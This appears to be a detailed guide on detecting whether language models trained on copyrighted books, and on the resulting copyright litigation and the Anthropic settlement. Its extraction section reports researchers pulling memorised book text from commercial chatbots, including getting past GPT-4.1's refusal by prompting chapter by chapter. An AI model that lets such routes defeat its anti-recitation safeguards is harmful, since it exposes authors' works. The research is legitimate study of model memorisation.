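The tests might have been too weak. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters. Their method, LiRA, trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Under realistic training conditions, the AUC still stayed below 0.7. Of the 1,000 texts LiRA ranked most likely to have been in one model's training data, 713 were. Half of all the texts were in that data, so picking at random would have found about 500. Many verdicts on single texts could also flip if the researchers retrained the target model with the data in a different order.

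Newer tests haven't done much better. In 2026, Shi and colleagues tried 18 of them on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, after matching texts used in training with unused ones on features such as wording and date. The best test reached an average AUC of 0.68. Min-K% averaged 0.66, but only 0.57 on the web pages, papers and code from the first and largest stage of training. Collections of maths problems raised the averages considerably, so a novelist shouldn't expect a score as high as 0.68. Without the matching, some scores rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42.

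Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment so far, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents, then repeated an official stage of OLMo 2's training with one randomly chosen document from each pair added to the data and nothing else changed. They compared the result with AI2's own model, which had been trained on the same data in the same order without those documents, a comparison at least as good as any an outsider could have for a commercial model.

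Even so, at a false positive rate of 1%, their main score detected only 3.8% of the documents that the model had been trained on once. Among the publisher's 1,000 books, that would mean about four correct accusations and nine false ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of text detected 31.4%.

Repetition makes a work easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into the training data several times, the test began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight copies. A bestseller with copies across the internet is therefore easier to detect than an obscure novel. Turning the model into a chatbot afterwards left 89% of the average effect intact. But the model had only one billion parameters, and frontier models may behave differently.

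### Testing many works together

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that these tests do work on language models, but only when they combine the faint signals from many documents. Banaei and colleagues found that with 13 of their matched pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the group, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The test needed 87 pairs when it used a less ideal comparison, an earlier published version of the same model.

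A publisher with hundreds of similar titles is better placed to test whether a model was trained on its books than a novelist with one. But the publisher also needs similar works for comparison that the company certainly didn't use, and these may be hard to find if someone has pirated the whole catalogue. A novelist can divide her book into hundreds of passages, but they aren't independent evidence, because the model could have learned many of them from one long fan page.

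Most of these tests also need the probability of every token, but many commercial services return only text. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate probabilities from the text alone. That would let outsiders test more models, but it doesn't strengthen the underlying signal.

### Why the false alarm rate is hard to know

To convince a sceptic that a company trained a model on her book, a writer has to show that the test rarely flags books the company didn't use. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can't be shown for a commercial model. To measure properly how often the test wrongly flags a book, she would need versions of the same model trained without hers, and only the company could make them.

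The usual substitute is to run the test on other books that the model can't have seen, which brings back the problem of dates and style. Comparing the published text with the author's unpublished drafts is cleverer, but it can fail too. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. If a company removed every line of the Harry Potter books from its training data, its model would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of articles and fan fiction about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the company had trained on the books.

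The OLMo experiment doesn't refute this argument. Banaei and colleagues could build their comparison because AI2 had published its data, the order in which the model was trained on it and an intermediate version of the model. Outsiders have none of these for GPT-6 Astra, so a membership score for a single book is little more than a reason to investigate.

### Extracting memorised text

The basic test is to give the model the start of a passage and compare its output with the real continuation. If a model can reproduce pages of a novel almost word for word, chance is not a serious explanation.

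With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the tester can calculate the chance of success directly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models. They used 50 tokens as the prompt and multiplied the probabilities of the next 50:

p = p(token 51) × p(token 52) × … × p(token 100)

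Even if each of the 50 tokens has a 90% probability, the whole sequence has only a 0.5% chance. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in about 1,000 attempts. They repeated the calculation every ten characters to the end of the book.

Most models had memorised very little of most books, with some extreme exceptions. The table gives the share of each of two novels that lay within passages each model could reproduce with at least the stated probability. Both novels are in Books3, which Meta used to train both models.

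| Book | Model | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 1 65B | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A work may be in a model's training data even if a test fails to extract it. Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book from just the opening words. But Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, would have learned almost nothing from an extraction test on his book *Sandman Slim*, although it was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly identified as training data, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

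Extraction can also fail because the prompt is too short. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Books published after Llama's training provided a check for false alarms. Nothing in them passed the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. In a second check, Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data included no whole copyrighted books, reproduced four short stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. All four were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A tester should therefore read the matching passages before counting them.

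### Extraction from commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four commercial models on 13 books, run in August and September 2025. The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the researchers used different settings for each model. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have learned it.

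GPT-4.1's low figure doesn't show that it had memorised little. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more when they tried each chapter separately. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but the text may still be in the model.

Text that only loosely resembles a book doesn't count as extraction. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and similar events, but Ahmed and colleagues found no passage that matched the book closely enough to count. A novelist who gets a convincing imitation of her style should compare it with her book word for word before drawing any conclusion.

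Even an exact copy doesn't show where the company got the text. It may have come from a pirated file, a printed copy that the company bought and scanned, or passages on other people's websites. Cooper and colleagues found that models from several companies had memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that appear all over the internet.

The edition can sometimes help identify which copy a model was trained on. The Books3 copy of *Harry Potter*, for instance, has British spellings such as "Mum". A scanning error that appears in only one pirated file would be a much better clue if the model repeated it. But a model may have learned a popular book from dozens of copies, and it will usually reproduce the most common spelling among them.

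### Planting a marker before publication

A publisher can avoid most of these problems by preparing the test in advance. Zhang and colleagues recommend a random canary, a meaningless string of characters that nobody would write by chance:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same kind and pick one at random.
2. Publish that string with the text, for example hidden in the code of a web page, and keep the other 999 secret.
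3. When a new model comes out, rank all 1,000 strings by the probability that the model gives them.

The published string has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1%, of ranking in the top ten by luck. In general, the false positive rate for a place in the top k of N strings is at most k/N. This holds because the published string is no more likely than the others to rank highly if the model was not trained on it. The publisher therefore doesn't have to estimate how the model would have behaved without the text.

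The string must be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. The publisher should also leave a dated copy of the full list with a lawyer. Otherwise, a sceptic could suspect the publisher of choosing the string after seeing the results.

A canary can easily fail to reach the training data, however. Companies clean web pages, which may remove hidden code, and a pirated e-book wouldn't contain the code of the publisher's website. Even if it does, a single appearance may have too little effect on the model to be detected. Repeating the string across many pages would help, but would also make it easier for a company to find and delete. The ranking also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

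Watermarking hides the signal in the wording. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the publisher has an AI model write or rewrite the text with slightly more green words than normal. A model that trains on enough of this text also starts to favour green words. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a passage with 28 green tokens (words or parts of words), where about nine would be normal. This would happen by chance about seven times in 100 trillion.

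Few novelists would let a machine adjust their sentences to add a watermark, and one book is also far too little text for detection. Zhang and colleagues say that detection works with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 5% is 500 billion tokens, or nearly four million novels of 100,000 words. Watermarking makes more sense for detecting use in a small, specialised dataset.

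### Choosing a method

It makes sense to search the datasets first, because that is free, and then try extraction with the most distinctive passages. Companies change their models often, so the tester should save the exact model name, the date, the settings and every prompt, including those from failed attempts. Someone who tests 20 books that were not in the training data, at a 5% false positive rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and reporting only that result would be misleading.

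| Method | Access needed | Strength of evidence | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching known datasets | A public list or index | Weak alone; strong if other evidence shows that the company trained on that dataset | Treating a match as proof of use |
| Asking for a summary | Any chatbot | Very weak | Mistaking knowledge from reviews for knowledge of the text |
| Quiz test | Many questions to the model, and similar unseen text | Weak for one book, moderate for a group | Mistaking recognition of human writing for memory |
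| Membership inference, one work | Token probabilities, and ideally a closely matched reference model | Weak | False accusations, and many missed works |
| Membership inference, many works | The same, plus similar works that the company didn't use | Moderate; strong for a fully open model | Mistaking a difference in date or style for a sign of training |
| Extraction | The text of the work, and a model that will continue it | Strong that the model learned the passage; weak on where the copy came from | Treating failure as proof of absence, or a famous quotation as proof of the whole book |
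| Random canary | Preparation before publication, and token probabilities afterwards | Strong if the choice was random and the publisher can prove it | Missing real use because the company removed the string or the model didn't memorise it |
| Watermark | Control over the wording, and a large share of the training text | Strong if detected | Missing real use because there was too little marked text |

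## Bringing a copyright claim over training data

A novelist whose book an AI company copied can sue it in a US federal court. What she can win depends heavily on when the book's copyright was registered, and her publisher may have forgotten to register it. It also depends on how the company got its copy. The largest payment to authors so far, Anthropic's $1.5 billion, was for downloading pirated books, and it came after a judge had ruled that training on books was lawful.

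### Ownership and registration

Only someone who owns the right to copy a book can sue over copying. The Authors Guild, a large US writers' organisation, explains in its guide *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* that an author who grants a publisher an exclusive licence in return for royalties makes the publisher the legal owner of that right but remains its "beneficial" owner. Either can sue. If the book goes out of print and the rights revert to the author, she becomes the legal owner again. A translator who received only a fee is not a beneficial owner, because beneficial ownership requires a continuing share of the income, according to the Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*.

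Copyright exists as soon as the author writes the book, but the owner of an American work must register it with the US Copyright Office before suing. An owner who registers late can still sue but can't get statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. To qualify for them, she must have registered before the copying began or within three months of first publication. Otherwise she has to prove what she lost, or what the company earned from her book in particular. Her loss may be little more than the price of one copy, and there is no established way to calculate one novel's share of a chatbot's profits.

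Registering within five years of publication also helps, because a court then presumes that the details on the certificate are true. The class action against Anthropic also required registration within that period. The table applies the class action's rules to four hypothetical novels, assuming that Anthropic downloaded each one and using the cut-off date of 10 August 2022.

| First published | Registered | Included? |
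|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2022 | 20 September 2022 | Yes, because the owner registered within three months |
| 1 March 2020 | 1 March 2022 | Yes, because registration came before the download and within five years |
| 1 March 2021 | 1 September 2022 | No, because registration came after the download |
| 1 March 2010 | 1 March 2016 | No, because registration came more than five years after publication |

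The third novelist lost about $3,000 for lack of a registration, which cost $45 or $65 online in 2025. If her contract said the publisher would register the book, she may have a claim against the publisher. Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they lost this way, and the Authors Guild hopes other publishers will do the same.

### The complaint

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out what the company did and which rights it infringed. It is best to list each kind of copying separately, because a company may have a good defence to one and none to another. The usual ones are:

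- downloading or keeping a pirated copy
- copying the book in order to train a model
- reproducing passages in the model's answers
- uploading the book to other people, which file-sharing software often does during a download
- removing the author's name or the copyright notice.

Leaving out a claim can mean the court never rules on that issue. The authors who sued Anthropic didn't claim that Claude had reproduced their books for users, so the judge didn't decide whether that would have been lawful.

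A copyright owner has three years to sue. Many courts count from when she discovered the copying or reasonably should have. Anthropic downloaded books from LibGen in June 2021 and authors sued it in August 2024, slightly more than three years later, so they might have needed that rule. The rule becomes harder to rely on as the press reports more about pirated datasets. A pending class action usually pauses the deadline for people in the proposed class, but not for an author whose book falls outside it.

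A copyright owner can also bring a claim to the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal that can award up to $30,000 without the expense of a federal lawsuit. But the company can decline to take part, and an AI company that fears thousands of similar claims probably would.

### Becoming a class

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge must first certify the class, which means finding that the members' claims have enough in common to decide together. Claims over training are difficult to certify because whether a model harms the market for a book may depend on the book's genre, its sales and how much of it the model can reproduce. Claims over downloading are much easier to certify because they all concern the same collections, downloaded by one company, and the catalogues list what was in them.

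Judge William Alsup therefore certified a class against Anthropic in July 2025 only for the piracy claims. His earlier ruling that training was fair use applied only to the three authors who had brought the case, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson.

Certification greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face. If the three plaintiffs had owned ten books between them, the most they could have won was $1.5 million. With a class covering almost half a million books, the maximum was about $72 billion. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the certification, but agreed to settle in August, before the court had decided and about three months before the trial.

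### The four factors

The company's main defence is fair use, on which the court weighs four factors:

1. The purpose of the use. It helps if the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. Making money from the copy counts against the company, though usually less.
2. The nature of the work. A novel gets stronger protection than a list of facts.
3. How much the company copied, compared with what its purpose needed. AI companies copy whole books, but judges also consider how much of the text reaches the public.
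4. The effect on the market for the work, and on its value. A copy that people use instead of buying the original is the clearest harm.

Judges weigh the factors together rather than counting how many favor each side, and they have mostly decided AI cases on the first and fourth. The table shows how three trial judges applied the factors in 2025.

| | Bartz: training | Bartz: pirated library | Kadrey v. Meta | Thomson Reuters v. Ross |
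|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Anthropic | Against | For Meta | Against Ross |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against | For Ross |
| Amount copied | For Anthropic | Against | For Meta | For Ross |
| Market effect | For Anthropic | Against | For Meta, for lack of evidence | Against Ross |
| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic had built a permanent digital library. It downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, mostly from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It trained its models on selections from the library.

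On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled on each use separately. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and found it to be fair use. The authors had complained that Claude would produce a flood of competing books, and he replied that the same could be said of teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also found that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because Anthropic had replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones and had not given the digital copies to anyone else.

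Alsup refused to excuse the pirated library. Anthropic had kept books there even after deciding not to train on them, and each download took the place of a copy the company could have bought. He said that buying a book later didn't undo the infringement but might reduce the damages.

It's debatable whether the source of a copy should be a separate question. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that taking training material from "unsavory sources" is relevant to market harm but isn't a distinct use. This fits the way courts usually treat copies that are only a step towards a lawful purpose. His argument is weaker for the books Anthropic kept and never trained on, because downloading them served no lawful purpose. Alsup's approach is also sensible in practice, because companies would otherwise have little reason to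 pay even the cover price if training is lawful.

### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, whose books the company had downloaded from shadow libraries. This was the second decision to find training fair use, as Sag says, but Chhabria wrote that training on protected books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, and that these authors had made the wrong arguments.

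The authors argued that Meta's Llama models could reproduce their books, but the evidence showed the models reproducing no more than about 50 words of any book. The authors also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected this argument, as Alsup had. He found it circular, because a company owes a fee only if the use needs permission, and that was what the court had to decide.

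Chhabria thought market dilution was a much stronger argument. A model trained on novels can help people produce huge numbers of new ones quickly and cheaply. Even if none of the new novels copies a sentence, they compete with human authors for readers and may reduce those authors' sales. He thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was poor because a child can't produce thousands of books. Meta won because the thirteen authors had barely mentioned dilution and offered no useful evidence of it.

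The usual objection is that copyright protects a work from copying and has never protected an author from competition. A romance writer can't sue a rival who read all her books and learned to write similar ones. Sag adds that individual rights are a poor fit for "speculative collective harms". If Meta had left one novelist's book out of Llama's training data, Llama would write romances just as well, so it is hard to see how copying her book in particular caused her loss.

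But the fourth factor has always covered more than one defendant and one book. The Supreme Court has said that judges should ask what would happen if everyone behaved as the defendant did. If every AI company trains on every romance, the harm to the writers may be large, even though training on any single book made little difference. Dilution therefore seems a legitimate argument at the fair-use stage, though it is hard to prove. An author would want sales figures from before and after the models came out, for genres with many AI-written books and for genres with few. A writer of short, formulaic thrillers might have a good case, while a biographer with a unique archive would struggle to show any harm.

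Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about downloading. He judged it by its purpose, which was training, so piracy alone did not defeat Meta's defence. Downloading pirated books thus cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, while Meta paid nothing on the main claim against it, even though both cases were in the same federal district. Chhabria left open a smaller claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them.

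### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The start-up Ross Intelligence built a search tool for lawyers and trained it on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that the publisher Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw service. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use, the ABA Journal reported. In 2023 he had thought that a jury might find the use fair. *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) notes that he called the issues "hard under existing precedent".

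On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld his decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The court treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case", in which one company had copied another's material to build a competing product. Ross had made that easy by conceding at the hearing that its tool and Westlaw were, "at some level", the same to a user (Sterne Kessler, *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*).

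Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court mainly for holding that copyright protected the headnotes. Under a rule called merger, copyright does not protect words that are almost the only way to express an idea. A one-sentence summary of a judge's decision may come close to that. Authors Alliance represents writers who want their work widely read, so it often favours broad fair use.

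The decision helps authors less than the headline suggests. Ross's tool found existing court decisions and wrote nothing new. The judges stressed that this was not a case about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports, though copyright lawyers expect others to test how far the reasoning extends. The ruling binds only courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. A company that trains a model on a textbook publisher's exercises to sell a rival set should worry about the ruling, but OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT competes much less directly with novels.

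### The cases against OpenAI

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is hearing the New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft together with cases brought by book authors and other news publishers. Both sides have asked him for summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. He can grant it only if no important fact is in dispute.

The news publishers' best argument concerns the purpose of the copying. According to PayAuthors, they say that ChatGPT serves the same purpose as they do, delivering news to readers. This argument is strongest when the chatbot fetches a current article to write an answer, because someone who reads the answer may not need the article. The publishers also say that OpenAI's and Microsoft's own experts admitted that the models didn't need news articles to learn to generalise. If that fairly describes what the experts said, the companies will find it hard to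 justify copying so many articles.

OpenAI answers that training extracts patterns from text and doesn't deliver the text to anyone. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes a page of excerpts from outsiders' briefs that the company published on 30 October. The outsiders include librarians, law professors and an investment firm. OpenAI presents all 20 briefs as support, although Sag's states that it supports neither party. The page leaves out a brief by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia agreed that training was probably fair use but thought that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. That distinction seems right, and it would give each side part of what it wants.

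The US government also filed a brief, telling Stein that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. He may find this persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. Officials haven't always agreed, either. The US Copyright Office accepted in a May 2025 draft report that market dilution could count against an AI company.

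The authors have a different strong point, their allegation that OpenAI downloaded their books from LibGen. If Stein follows Alsup, they could win on the downloading even if he finds that the training was fair use. If he follows Chhabria, they will probably need evidence of lost sales.

The amount at stake depends partly on how Stein counts the works. The news publishers are suing over 10.8 million works and want statutory damages for each article. At the $750 minimum, that comes to $8.1 billion. But the law treats a compilation as one work. If he counted each day's newspaper as one work, and each held 100 articles, there would be 108,000 works and the minimum would fall to $81 million.

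The court had not ruled on the motions as of 2 November 2026, so anyone relying on either side's position should check the docket. The losing side will almost certainly appeal.

### Damages

Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award up to $150,000 if the company infringed wilfully, or as little as $200 if the company had no reason to know that it was infringing. The number of copies doesn't matter, so a company that copied one novel a thousand times owes one award.

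| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the Anthropic settlement before costs | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic therefore agreed to pay about four times the ordinary minimum, or 2% of the maximum. Authors can reasonably call that cheap, because the company knew that the sites were pirate libraries. But $750 is the most common award in copyright cases. A jury could also have found for Anthropic, and an appeals court might have ruled that the claims could not proceed as a class action or reduced a very large award as constitutionally excessive.

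### What the Anthropic settlement covers

The settlement covers 482,460 books, far fewer than the seven million files, partly because many files were duplicates or lacked an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*, from Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about bad deals, also cites the registration rules. Several Italian publishers were among those who objected to being left out. Foreign owners can sue in the United States without registering, but they can't get statutory damages if they do, so they had little leverage.

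Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) shows how narrow it is:

- Class members give up claims over past copying of the listed books as "inputs", which includes both the piracy and the training.
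- They keep any claim about what Claude writes, and any claim about conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.
- People whose books are not on the list keep all their claims.
- Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and copies made from them, except where it has a legal duty to preserve them.

Anthropic does not have to delete any model, and it states that neither collection was in the training data of any model it has sold. News reports often say otherwise. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), for instance, describes the payment as compensation for training Claude on pirated copies. Anthropic's statement doesn't cover research models or pirated books from other sources. But if it is accurate, the settlement isn't evidence of what training on a book is worth.

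The court received 54 objections and comments. Some authors wanted more money, while others wanted Claude to credit its sources, or wanted Anthropic to delete its models or license books in future. Martínez-Olguín overruled all the objections, saying that the other remedies went beyond the case and that authors who wanted more money had not weighed the risk of losing. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, whom the judge had no duty to hear. The judge is right that these people keep their claims, but a claim is worth very little if the author did not register the copyright in time.

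The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees, then lowered their request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million, or 3.75 times their normal hourly charges. Her reduction from $187.5 million was worth about $195 to the owners of each claimed book.

### Whether to opt out

The copyright owners of 1,802 books left the class to keep their right to sue. The deadline was strict, though the judge accepted a late filing from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke and could not read the English notice. The judge refused one from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer who had received several notices and filed almost five months late.

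Suppose that a novelist owns all the rights to one listed book. If she stays in, she gets about $3,127. If she opts out, has a 50% chance of winning and owes her lawyer 40% of any award, she does better only if she expects an award of at least:

$3,127 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6) ≈ $10,400

The odds and the lawyer's share are invented, but they explain why most people stayed in the settlement. Opting out makes sense for an author who expects a jury to be angry about deliberate piracy, or for a group that can share costs. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out, including Esquivel, have filed joined lawsuits against Anthropic.

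### From approval to payment

By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed books, or 91.3%. The rate in most class actions is around 10%. The calculation for each claimed book, before interest, is:

| | |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for running the settlement | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | −$45,000 |
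| Left for owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| Divided by 440,490 claimed books | about $3,127 |

If owners had claimed every book, each would have earned about $2,855, so the unclaimed ones added roughly $270.

Few traditionally published authors receive the whole sum. The default for most books is an equal split between author and publisher, which leaves the author about $1,564, or $782 each if the book has two authors. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and stands to receive about $21 million. The publisher owned the right that Anthropic infringed, and publishing contracts commonly divide such awards equally, but many authors resent the split because the publisher didn't write the book. Authors who self-published or whose rights have reverted keep the whole sum.

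The split also caused most of the delay. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reported that in September, many authors learned from their claim notices that a publisher had claimed a share it wasn't entitled to. The administrator extended the time for disputing a claim from 30 days to 60. If an author and publisher still disagree, a court-appointed special master decides, and neither can appeal.

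*Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) reported that the first payments would come in the first half of November. They slipped to the week of 23 November and seem to have gone out then. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Verge that the novelist Courtney Milan had received hers by 26 November. Wizards of the Coast, which owns about 400 *Dungeons & Dragons* books on the list, said it would pass its share of about $1.2 million on to the writers.

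The first instalment was $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the total, and went only to owners who agreed on the split. Anthropic has to pay the last $450 million within 30 days of its stock-market listing on 19 November, so by about 19 December. The owners of each book should then receive roughly another $920, plus interest. An author with a disputed claim should correct it through the settlement website now. If the publisher won't agree, she should send the special master her contract or the letter that returned her rights.

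### London and Munich

Two European rulings in November 2025, a week apart, reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains the works it learned from.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain, and British copyright law doesn't cover copying abroad. It argued instead that the model was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November the High Court rejected this argument because the model doesn't store the photographs. Getty won only a small trade mark claim over images that bore its watermark. It later got permission to appeal.

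The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT would recite in response to simple prompts. On 11 November the regional court ruled that the model contained the lyrics and that memorising them was copying. The EU allows companies to copy text in order to analyse it, but the court held that this exception didn't cover lyrics that stayed in the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the recitations, rejecting the argument that users were to blame. OpenAI could appeal.

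The choice of country explains only part of the difference. GEMA could show the court that the model reproduced its lyrics almost word for word, while Getty had mostly lost the chance to argue about copying. If Stability had trained its model in London, Getty might well have won, since Britain has no general fair-use rule and its exception for analysing text and data covers only non-commercial research. Owners who can choose where to sue therefore have reason to find out first where the training took place. If it took place in the United States, a German court may still help an owner whose work the model reproduces.

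### What each company response gives creators

Companies respond to creators in four main ways, and many combine them. OpenAI, for example, has signed licences with some news publishers while fighting others in court.

| Response | What creators get | What they give up or still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Payment, and a say over future use | Mostly available to large publishers; authors depend on their contracts |
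| Opt-out | Possibly exclusion from future training | No money, and no effect on existing models |
| Settlement | Money for past copying | No ruling on the law, and no control over the future |
| Continued defence | A ruling that may help everyone, and evidence from discovery | Nothing for years, and perhaps nothing at all |

A licence is the best of these options for those who can get one. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors a three-year deal with an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, for $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. An author could refuse the deal, and her $2,500 would be more than the $1,564 she would get as her half of the Anthropic settlement. News companies get much larger sums. Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

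AI companies argue that they couldn't license everything, and Sag agrees that licensing "at internet scale is impossible". That is plausible for web pages but a weak excuse for books. A few large publishers control many of the books AI companies most want, and the Anthropic administrator reached possible owners of 99.5% of the listed titles.

Opt-outs burden companies the least. EU law lets companies mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved her rights, which on websites she must do in a form that software can read. Elsewhere, honouring such a notice is mostly voluntary. A newspaper can block a company's crawler from its own site, but a novelist can't add a notice to a pirated copy of her book on someone else's site. In 2024 OpenAI promised to build Media Manager, a tool that would let owners say how OpenAI may use their works, but it missed its own 2025 deadline. The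 news publishers suing OpenAI object to opt-outs altogether, because copyright normally requires the copier to ask first.

Anthropic settled without admitting wrongdoing. Authors got money much sooner than a trial and appeals would have allowed, but the settlement sets no price for future training, and FKKS's *What You Need to Know About the Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* points out that the company can go on training on books it acquires legally. Under Alsup's ruling, it only needs to buy one copy of each. Some authors told NPR that the payment was small compensation for a continuing threat (Veltman, 2026, *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*). On that view, authors suing companies that refuse to settle still have the most to gain, because only a judgment can establish that training itself requires payment, though a judgment could also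 establish that it doesn't. In late November another group of authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries.
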